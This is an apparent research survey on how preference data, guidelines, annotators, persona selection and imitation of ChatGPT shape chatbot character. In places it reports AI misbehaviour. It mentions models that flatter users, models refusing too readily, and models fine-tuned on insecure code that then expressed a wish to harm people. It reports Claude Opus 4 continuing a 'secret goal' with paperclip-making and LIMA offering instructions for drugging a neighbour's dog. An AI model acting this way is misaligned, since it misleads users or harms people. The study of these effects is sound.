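Findeis and colleagues analyzed 10,000 English conversations collected on Chatbot Arena between June and August 2024. Voters most strongly favored more structured formatting, with a strength of 0.17, followed by greater length at 0.16 and factual correctness, as judged by an AI annotator, at 0.11. Conciseness came last, at −0.09. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate on the site by 19 points even with length held constant, so voters' preference for structure is not just a preference for length.

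Voters' preference for long replies depended on the task. Conciseness counted in favor of a reply for professional emails (strength 0.10) and against it for songwriting (−0.12). More formal language counted in favor of a résumé or cover letter and slightly against an email. These differences look more like sensible judgments about each task than habit. But if a reward model learns only the overall preference for longer replies, the resulting chat model will make some emails too long.

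Taste in formatting also varies from person to person. In Community Alignment, replies in paragraphs had a win rate 48 points lower than replies in bullet points. Because the dataset identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues could estimate each person's preferences separately, and they found more variation on this feature than on any other. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices would learn to write lists for all users, including those who prefer paragraphs.

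Preferences about tone differ more between datasets than preferences about formatting. Movva and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check 10,000 random pairs of replies from each of several datasets for the same features. Flippant jokes raised a reply's win rate on Chatbot Arena and on Reddit, where users vote on one another's replies, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data. Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly preferred an informal tone, while among PRISM's annotators the largest effect was a dislike of informality. Findeis and colleagues, using their own list of traits, also found that PRISM's annotators preferred politer and less casual replies.

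Anthropic told its workers that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, so they may have rejected a flippant joke because of that instruction rather than because they were more serious people. PRISM's annotators often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is riskier. Reddit users were reading a forum and had no assistant in mind. The people, instructions, topics and candidate replies all differ between datasets, and each could account for part of the difference in taste. Developers often combine such datasets, and the opposing tastes may then cancel out or affect the model in ways that are hard to predict.

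MultiPref avoids much of this difficulty, because different kinds of annotators judged the same replies. For each of 10,000 conversations, the dataset has judgments from two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, with the human work shared among many people. Findeis and colleagues divided the experts' and non-experts' judgments into two samples each, which gave these strengths:

| Trait | Experts (two samples) | Non-experts (two samples) | GPT-4 Turbo |
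|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all favored longer replies, though experts did so least. The researchers suggest that non-experts, and GPT-4 Turbo even more so, may rely on simpler rules of thumb. On this evidence, hiring experts would make an assistant slightly less wordy, and replacing people with GPT-4 Turbo would make it slightly wordier. The shared preference fits the idea that adding annotators doesn't remove a taste they have in common. It could also reflect shared instructions, or the longer replies may have been better.

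These results describe choices, and it is harder to show that the same tastes ended up in a particular model. The clearest hint comes from Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025 while an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts that the experimental one had answered. The experimental version was almost always more verbose (strength 0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96), and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95) and less formal (−0.37 for formality). Voters on the site reward greater length, heavier formatting and informality. The comparison does not show how Meta trained either version, so it cannot establish that votes caused the differences.

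On 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more verbose than OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.70), while GPT-5 was less verbose than GPT-4o (−0.21) and used much less bold and italic text (−0.65). If voters' tastes alone decided how models write, the leading models of 2025 should have been more alike.

### Values and subject matter

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited the values in HH-RLHF. They drew up seven groups of values from articles in philosophy, ethics and science studies, and five researchers assigned one group to each of 6,501 items. The five agreed closely on a shared trial set of 200 items, with a score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. They labeled 37% of the items as information seeking and 31% as wisdom or knowledge. Empathy and helpfulness accounted for 6%, and justice and human or animal rights for 3%.

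Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will be poor at empathy or at reasoning about rights. But their labels mostly follow what the user asked about. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as wisdom, and one about buying a slave counts as justice. To cover the whole dataset, they trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to the chosen and rejected replies separately. The shares were almost identical, with 33.84% of chosen and 33.71% of rejected items classified as wisdom, and 1.76% of each as justice.

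If annotators had favored one value over another, the chosen replies should have contained more of it. This is a weak test because the two versions of a conversation usually differ only in the last reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens, which in longer conversations may not have included that reply. *Value Imprint* is therefore better evidence of what the conversations were about than of annotators' tastes. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the users' side of the conversations, and they asked about facts and practical help much more than about justice. This also influences the model, because it trains on some kinds of conversation more than others, but it would not by itself make an assistant flattering or cautious.

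The manual reading did turn up some troubling choices. In one conversation, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women. The chosen reply proposed redefining what a woman is and calling women "Wombo".

### Whose tastes they are

If annotators' tastes shape a model's character, the makeup of the crowd matters. In a survey of OpenAssistant's volunteers, 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26, though respondents differed widely in education, motives and knowledge of AI. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset is bound to reflect its contributors' values and interests, and that the most active volunteers are probably overrepresented. Only 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, answered the survey. The project announced it on Discord, a chat platform, where it would mainly have reached people who were active at the time. The volunteers as a whole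 may have been less skewed toward young men, but the most active contributors, who wrote a large share of the messages, were also more likely to answer.

These figures show who could have influenced the data. Kilcher and colleagues did not test whether young men write or rank replies differently from other people.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, approached the matter from the other end, by comparing models' opinions with those of 60 groups of Americans. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, and compared this with how people in a group had answered. Their score for the match, averaged over all questions, is

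$$1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{group}})}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers on the scale and $W$ is the average number of steps by which answers would have to move for the two distributions to coincide. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next option down scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

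The base models came closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. The researchers suggest that these models all learned from similar pools of internet writers. OpenAI's fine-tuned models came closer to liberal, well-educated, high-income and nonreligious people. The base model davinci matched liberals and very conservative people about equally well, at 0.774 and 0.772, whereas the fine-tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people.

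Fine-tuning moved the answers of OpenAI's model away from those of both liberals and conservatives, though further from conservatives'. One reason is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people in real groups disagree. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which Santurkar and colleagues call close to a caricature of liberal opinion. On religion, however, its answers were closer to those of conservatives than to those of liberals.

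OpenAI's fine-tuned models came to resemble the groups that supplied InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, an age group that every model matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues decline to conclude that the contractors caused the shift, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models. OpenAI also screened its contractors for agreement with its own researchers and gave them instructions, so a liberal lean could come from the company. AI21's fine-tuned model stayed closest to moderates and people with low incomes, though its scores also edged toward liberals. Training on human data does not shift every model equally, so the details of the data or the method must matter.

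Later studies suggest that survey answers are a less reliable guide to a model's opinions than they first seemed. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) summarizes work in which models' answers were unstable and highly sensitive to how researchers asked the question. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group narrows the gap to that group's real answers but doesn't close it, as Santurkar and colleagues also found. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an even smaller effect for one model. When the researchers replaced the entire demographic description in an ordinary prompt, the answers moved by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably toward what the group thinks. A model's overall lean may still be evidence about its training, but a model that matches a group on average has not necessarily learned that group's views, let alone from annotators who belonged to it.

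Whether an unrepresentative group of annotators is a problem depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers, those whose judgments serve as evidence, and those who have the authority to decide. Screening annotators for agreement, as OpenAI did, makes sense if they stand in for the designers, because disagreement is then noise. But if they are supposed to represent a population's preferences, the same screening removes people whose views the developer needs to record.

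### Whether a rating records a taste

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preferences to record, contrary to what everything so far assumes. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form preferences on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. Other annotators have firm preferences, but about different things. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean comforting.

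The researchers looked for cases where one annotator had rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such pairs in PRISM, and in 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. Forty-four of the PRISM cases involved an identical prompt and reply. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases there was nothing to have a real preference about, and that in another 14, two reasonable standards conflicted. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

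In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction, so it will not average out. The pattern could be partly mechanical, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The 18.6% figure also comes from ratings of prompts, whereas most preference data records choices between two replies. The researchers accept that such choices are often easier and more stable, especially when one reply is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering annotators improves a reward model.

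In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to choose the better of two replies in a series of conversations and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. One participant had picked a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

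The experiment shows that people's stated reasons are a poor guide to why they chose. One of the checks on Movva and colleagues' features relied on annotators' explanations, so this finding weakens it. The experiment also suggests that many choices are close calls. Wu's participants agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time. The result is not an error rate for preference data, since an annotation platform records the original click and nobody swaps it. Participants also could not see the two replies side by side when they explained themselves, so some may have forgotten which was which.

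Noise of this kind can affect a model's character even if it doesn't favor any kind of reply. Wu trained small reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the chosen and rejected labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, too little for most developers to notice. As more labels were swapped, one model's scores became more correlated with reply length. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half swapped, when the labels carried no information. A developer with noisy data might therefore get a wordy assistant even if the annotators had no strong taste for long replies.

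Still, annotators who are inconsistent individually can be consistent as a group. In MultiPref, the two samples of experts differed by at most 0.02 on every trait in the table, and so did the two samples of non-experts. Someone who scores a greeting at 10 one day and 100 the next may still choose the longer reply slightly more often than chance, and across thousands of pairs the reward model learns that preference. The inconsistency mostly undermines the idea that preference data records considered values, and much less the idea that annotators share habitual preferences about length and format.

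Averaging would not help if the conditions of the work pushed many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction $f$ of judgments comes from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the overall chance rises by $f\delta$ however many annotators there are. With $f$ at 0.2 and $\delta$ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12. If the reference model gave each reply half the time, even this small difference would lead the ideal policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 to give the comforting one 77% of the time.

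The numbers are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this happens to people who rank replies, and most of what they cite about strain comes from content moderators. They say the hypothesis would lose support if, after researchers allowed for changes in topics and instructions, annotators' choices stayed the same over a long session and over months of work. Checking this requires records of who judged what and when, and public datasets seldom include what an annotator had been reading beforehand.

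## The case that datasets select or copy an existing character

If annotators only pick a character that the model can already play, they don't need detailed guidelines or strong tastes. In one version of this idea, the base model can imitate many kinds of people because it has learned from text by and about them, and the conversation data determines which kind it imitates. In the other, the character is ChatGPT's, and it spread to other models through datasets that contain ChatGPT's replies, sometimes without the developers' knowledge.

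### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues ran the LIMA experiment to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", the long first stage that produces the base model, and later training only teaches it which style of reply to use with users. If that is right, a small dataset should be enough to teach that style.

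Crowdworkers compared LIMA's replies with those of other chat models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's as equal or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as much training data did not improve the replies.

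The best evidence for the hypothesis is how LIMA handled conversations. It could hold one even though none of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues, it failed on only one of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model how to converse from scratch.

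LIMA's fine-tuning examples may also be too few to determine its whole character. When a user asked how to get a coworker to leave his girlfriend, LIMA's reply began, "It is unethical to try to break up a happy couple." But when another user wanted to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet at night, LIMA replied that it had used Benadryl on dogs before, and gave instructions. Zhou and colleagues had filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, so the claim about dosing dogs more likely came from forum posts in the pretraining text. The examples gave LIMA a format and a general tone, but apparently didn't establish what it should object to.

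Later tests have mostly challenged the hypothesis on abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared fine-tuning a base model on LIMA's examples with fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of either math problems or multi-step reasoning questions. The specialized training worked far better on those tasks. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites conflicting results on whether fine-tuning teaches anything new. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. None of this refutes the claim about style, which matters more for an assistant's character.

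### A prompt instead of a dataset

Before Anthropic collected its crowdworker data, its researchers got a base model to act as an assistant without any fine-tuning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put a 4,600-word prompt in front of each conversation and let the model continue the text. Two of them had written the prompt without much planning. It consists mainly of 14 invented conversations between people and an AI assistant.

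jareddk's *Train an AI Assistant to Be Helpful and Honest*, a page on GitHub, reproduces the prompt. It opens by describing an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". This AI adds caveats when it is unsure, but does not let caution get too much in the way of being useful.

In these conversations, the assistant has several habits that users of later chatbots would recognize. When someone wants a "sanity-check" on a medical issue, it says it has no specific medical expertise and people should always consult a doctor. When someone asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is hazy. When pressed, it answers and asks the user to double-check. Two years later, LAION required OpenAssistant's volunteers to include similar disclaimers and referrals.

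The assistant never refuses a dangerous request or resists manipulation in the prompt's 14 conversations, but Askell and colleagues found that the prompted models often avoided harmful behavior. They wrote about 50 test questions on harm, each with a better and a worse reply, and the prompt made large models more likely to favor the better one. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity and changed how it varied with model size. When the opening text was toxic, the reduction was greatest in the largest models.

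Selection of an existing character is a good explanation for how a chat model can refuse dangerous requests without being shown examples of refusal. In ordinary text, a polite and honest helper seldom gives instructions for building a bomb, so a model that continues text about such a helper will tend to avoid giving them too.

The researchers then trained the prompt's effect into the model, so that it no longer had to precede every conversation. They call this context distillation, and its loss is

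$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large general collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions. Training pushes the new model to predict without the prompt what the original model would predict with it. Contractors slightly preferred the original model with the prompt, choosing it over the trained model about 53% of the time.

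Anthropic's crowdworkers compared replies from models that started out with this character, so caveats and referrals to doctors were probably common before anyone voted. The workers' votes could strengthen or weaken those habits, but two researchers had already outlined the assistant's character in a written description with examples. The experiment therefore also supports the case for guidelines, and it shows that a large model can fill in traits the description leaves out.

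### Traits inside the base model

If a base model can already play many characters, its internal activity should contain some trace of them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control character traits. Each layer of the model's neural network passes a long list of numbers to the next, and a persona vector is a direction in the space of those numbers. Adding the vector to a layer's output makes the model's text show more of a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers also use these vectors to predict how a dataset will change a model.

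Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the point at which such directions form. They used OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published saved copies from different stages of pretraining, and examined 17 of them. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers wrote descriptions of a character called Alex, who might agree with people whether or not they are right, and had the model continue the text. They did the same with a description of the opposite trait. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not show the intended trait. The vector for a trait $\tau$ at layer $l$ is the difference between the average activity in the two remaining sets:

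$$v_{\tau,l} = \bar{h}^{+}_{\tau,l} - \bar{h}^{-}_{\tau,l}$$

To check that the vector worked, they added it to the layer's activity $h_l$ while the model responded to neutral prompts:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{v_{\tau,l}}{\lVert v_{\tau,l} \rVert}$$

In this formula, $\mu_l$ is the typical size of the activity at that layer and $c$ sets the strength of the push. If the text becomes more sycophantic, the direction is related to sycophancy.

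Working vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The four traits developed at different speeds. The vector for evil reached full strength within about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The vectors kept shifting during pretraining, but those from early copies still worked on the finished chat model. A second open model, Apertus, gave broadly similar results, although its earliest available copy was from 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

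Training on demonstrations weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector, and the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors did not drop until direct preference optimization. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume".

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A vector for sycophancy shows that a model can flatter when someone steers it that way, but not that the assistant flatters by default. A model that has read much of the internet should be able to write a flatterer, just as it can write a murderer. Users complain about how much the assistant flatters them, and by the researchers' own account, later training determines that amount.

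The study makes it unlikely that annotators taught the model what flattery is, but the flattery in the base model's text may not be the kind that chatbot users meet. The researchers looked for three forms in the continuations: validating someone's emotions, being indirect about a problem, and accepting a doubtful premise. Emotional validation was rare at every stage, though they think their prompts may partly explain this.

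### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues generalize these findings in their persona selection model. It holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not present the idea as new, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior it explains.

In a strict version, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. If $k$ is a possible character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the reply in the training data, then

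$$P(k \mid x, y) \propto P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

On this view, a training reply makes a character more probable if that character would have been likely to give it. Suppose the model initially gives a 90% probability to the assistant being a frank expert and 10% to it being a flatterer. The expert opens 5% of replies with a compliment, and the flatterer 50%. The flatterer's probability rises to 53% after one training reply that opens with a compliment, and to 99% after three. Real training is less tidy, but the arithmetic shows how a small dataset could determine which character a model adopts.

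The strict version also predicts that a model will acquire traits together. For example, training on a dataset with many compliments and no factual errors could still make a model agree with false claims, because flatterers often do.

Marks and colleagues cite experiments that show this kind of spillover. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests later expressed a wish to harm people. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the models did not become broadly hostile. The code was essentially the same, but in the second case it no longer suggested a malicious author. The researchers also started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal, and the model continued with making paperclips, a goal that is hard to trace to any guideline or annotator but is common in stories about AI takeover.

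They also describe a result that does not fit the strict version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide whether the assistant had to answer a probability question about dice (heads) or help poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 variants, the base model behind it usually gave heads and tails nearly equal probability. The assistant's character should not affect how a coin lands, so training must have done more than select a character for the assistant's own lines.

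Even if a dataset only selects an existing character, it determines which one appears. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely characters takes only ten bits of information, all of which come from the dataset, so a small dataset may be enough. A developer can therefore still have considerable influence with few examples.

Zhou and colleagues made this choice when they prepared LIMA. They selected Reddit posts by hand because voters there often reward jokes and trolling over serious answers, and they left the popular answers to general questions out of the training data. They also removed Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long. When they trained a smaller model on data that had not been filtered for quality and style, its replies scored about half a point lower on a six-point scale. With different choices, the same base model might have taken on a joking character. But if the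 persona selection model is right, people who prepare a dataset only partly control which other traits come along with the ones they choose.

### Copying ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, other developers could cheaply give their models an assistant's character by training them on ChatGPT's replies. ShareGPT made many of these replies public. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT this training transferred. They combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT answers from a research collection and from public Discord channels. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on increasing amounts of this text and compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's.

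ChatGPT's replies to the same prompt vary, so the researchers also compared them with a second set from ChatGPT to show how well a perfect copy would score. The last column below is the share of the gap between LLaMA and this second set that training closed.

| Similarity to ChatGPT | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT reply | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
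| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Tone changed fastest. After 20 million tokens, 99% of replies sounded authoritative, while the match with ChatGPT on using lists had reached only 50%. As training continued, the models' text also became less toxic, because they learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does.

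Imitation training transferred ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. On a test of factual questions, the smaller LLaMA model's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% and the larger one's from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Yet crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. One published answer about machine learning has the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but is completely wrong. A model can therefore sound overconfident even if no annotator preferred overconfidence, because it can copy the tone of a more accurate chatbot.

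Narrower data did improve factual accuracy. Training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised it to 22% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. On this evidence, broad imitation mainly transfers a persona, so it is an effective way to copy traits such as hedging or refusing.

### Chatbot text in human datasets

Chatbot text also entered datasets that were supposed to be written by humans. OpenAssistant banned pasted ChatGPT replies and searched for telltale phrases, but the search could find chatbot text only where the wording identified its source. If a volunteer deleted such a phrase, the chatbot's lists, tone and caveats would remain. The project acknowledged that some chatbot text probably remained in the dataset. It used such text openly in the training mixture for its Falcon model, which included 16,963 conversations from the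 Vicuna set and 29,899 examples from OpenAssistant.

Paid workers have a stronger incentive to use a chatbot, since it lets them finish sooner. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a detector on human-written summaries from an earlier study and on summaries by ChatGPT. The detector classified between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, depending on how strict they made it. Workers pasted nothing into five of the summaries, and at the stricter setting the detector classified all five as human-written.

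Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested ways to stop this in a larger study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. They assigned 720 workers on Prolific, a platform for research participants, to nine versions of the same task. With no restrictions, an estimated 28% of workers used a chatbot. Asking workers to use their own words made almost no difference. Asking them directly not to use chatbots, and also showing the abstract as an image they could not copy, reduced the rate to 16%. Of 31 workers whose behavior gave them away, such as by finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted using a chatbot.

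The machine-written summaries were more similar to each other than the human ones were, but they kept more of the essential keywords (40% compared with 31%). A developer who filters human data for quality could therefore end up with more chatbot text.

Text from a single chatbot also behaves differently from many people's individual habits. Suppose people add caveats to 20% of their replies and the chatbot to 80%. If a third of the replies in a dataset come from the chatbot, the overall rate is

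$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 20\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 80\% = 40\%$$

Recruiting more annotators won't make caveats less common in the dataset if the new annotators use the chatbot just as often, even if none of them likes caveats. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't reduce the effect of a shared taste either.

These estimates come from summarization, which chatbots do easily, so the amount of hidden chatbot text in assistant datasets such as Dolly and No Robots could be quite different. But crowd workers have continued to use chatbots. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models to answer open-ended questions.

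Copying ChatGPT cannot explain everything, because OpenAI's InstructGPT data and Anthropic's crowdworker data both predate it. Copying also doesn't explain where ChatGPT's own habits came from. OpenAI trained its earlier assistants on the work of contractors it had screened and instructed, and any model that imitates ChatGPT inherits the results of whatever choices OpenAI and its annotators made. A caveat in an OpenAssistant model may therefore reflect the judgment of OpenAI's contractors more than that of LAION's volunteers. ShareGPT's users also shaped their dataset by posting only the conversations they thought worth sharing.

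The two versions of the explanation have since begun to overlap. Marks and colleagues observe that information about earlier chatbots ends up in pretraining data and seems to influence the personas of current assistants. A base model trained on recent web text may therefore have learned ChatGPT as one of its characters, and a few polite replies with numbered lists could be enough to select it. Askell and colleagues prompted their base models in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Those models avoided harm without being taught to, which is better evidence for a character drawn from human writing than similar behavior in a newer model would be.

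## What changes when only the dataset changes

The three explanations predict different results when developers train one base model on several datasets. If guidelines matter most, the assistants should differ where the instructions differed. If annotators' tastes matter most, the assistants should differ where the annotators differed, even under similar instructions. If datasets mainly select a character that the base model already has, quite different datasets should produce similar assistants. Researchers have made several such comparisons, but most changed more than one thing at once.

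### One base model, twelve datasets

In the first large comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of twelve datasets, all in the same chat format, and gave the resulting models the same tests. For open-ended requests, they used GPT-4 to compare each model's replies to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Other tests measured how often a model wrote toxic text when prompted to, and how often it gave true and informative answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

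| Training data | Who wrote the replies | Average reply in the data (tokens) | Win rate | Toxic text | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA itself) | – | – | – | 82.6% | 23.6% |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 91.3 | 13.7% | 78.9% | 32.9% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 212.5 | 58.1% | 5.2% | 48.6% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 64.6 | 21.9% | 58.1% | 39.8% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 161.8 | 63.1% | 1.2% | 56.7% |
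| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other chatbots | 357.8 | 70.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

The large differences in win rate mostly follow the length of the models' replies. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a reply, so a linear fit accounts for 92% of the variation in win rates. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, since it does well on other tasks, but they warn that such scores may not reflect ability alone. The Dolly model did slightly better than the OpenAssistant model on a test of factual knowledge (45.6% against 43.3%), yet its win rate was less than a quarter as high.

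Length is part of an assistant's manner, but it is weak evidence of character. A reply can be long because it contains caveats, compliments, examples or a lecture, and Wang and colleagues counted none of these. We also can't tell from their win rates whether a model flatters or explains thoroughly.

The toxicity results are more relevant to character. People wrote both Dolly and OpenAssistant, yet the model trained on Dolly produced toxic text fifteen times as often as the one trained on OpenAssistant. The guidelines could explain this, because LAION had volunteers flag hate speech while Databricks gave its employees little direction about manner. But when Wang and colleagues trained a LLaMA model of about half the size on the same OpenAssistant data, it produced toxic text 39.2% of the time instead of 5.2%. The base model can therefore also have a large effect on toxicity, so the guidelines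 alone may not explain the gap between Dolly and OpenAssistant.

Training on replies from newer chatbots had the strongest effect on toxicity. The models trained on GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT wrote toxic text less often than ChatGPT itself, which did so 27.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to refuse too readily. If so, a model trained on a chatbot's replies can exaggerate one of the chatbot's traits.

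The fairest comparison in the table is between the two Alpaca datasets. GPT4-Alpaca pairs Alpaca's 52,002 prompts with replies from GPT-4. With the base model and prompts unchanged, training on the new replies reduced toxicity from 58.1% to 1.2% and nearly tripled the win rate, so the choice of topics can't explain these changes. But GPT-4's replies were also two and a half times as long, and GPT-4 is a more capable model, so the result reflects all the differences between the two models that wrote the replies.

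A dataset's effect can also disappear when developers mix it with others. Wang and colleagues combined OpenAssistant and Dolly with two large collections adapted from older language tasks. OpenAssistant supplied about 14% of the examples, and the resulting model wrote toxic text 76.9% of the time, almost as often as a model trained on Dolly alone. Adding GPT-written data to this mixture reduced the rate to 0.1%. They also trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the larger mixture. The base model made a large difference even with the same data, as win rates judged by GPT-4 ranged from 23.5% for Pythia to 57.3% for LLaMA 2.

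Fierro and colleagues compared ten LLaMA models fine-tuned on ten of these twelve datasets. They measured consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. This is narrower than having a stable persona, since a model could be perfectly consistent in this sense and still flatter one user and lecture the next. LLaMA completed reworded factual statements in the same way 81.9% of the time. Most of the fine-tuned models did better, up to 84.8%, while OpenAssistant's model managed 80.5%, though its difference from LLaMA could be noise. When the researchers reworded the instructions for a multiple-choice test, the OpenAssistant model's accuracy varied by 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 for the other nine.

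Kilcher and colleagues, OpenAssistant's developers, made a smaller comparison with two versions of Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter base model. They trained one version only on the project's top-ranked conversations and the other on the mixture that included chatbot conversations. The first had a chat rating of 1192 and the second 1053. On the Elo scale, a 139-point gap means the first should win about 69% of direct comparisons. But the second did better on a set of OpenAI's test tasks (0.44 against 0.26) and on programming (0.13 against 0.09).

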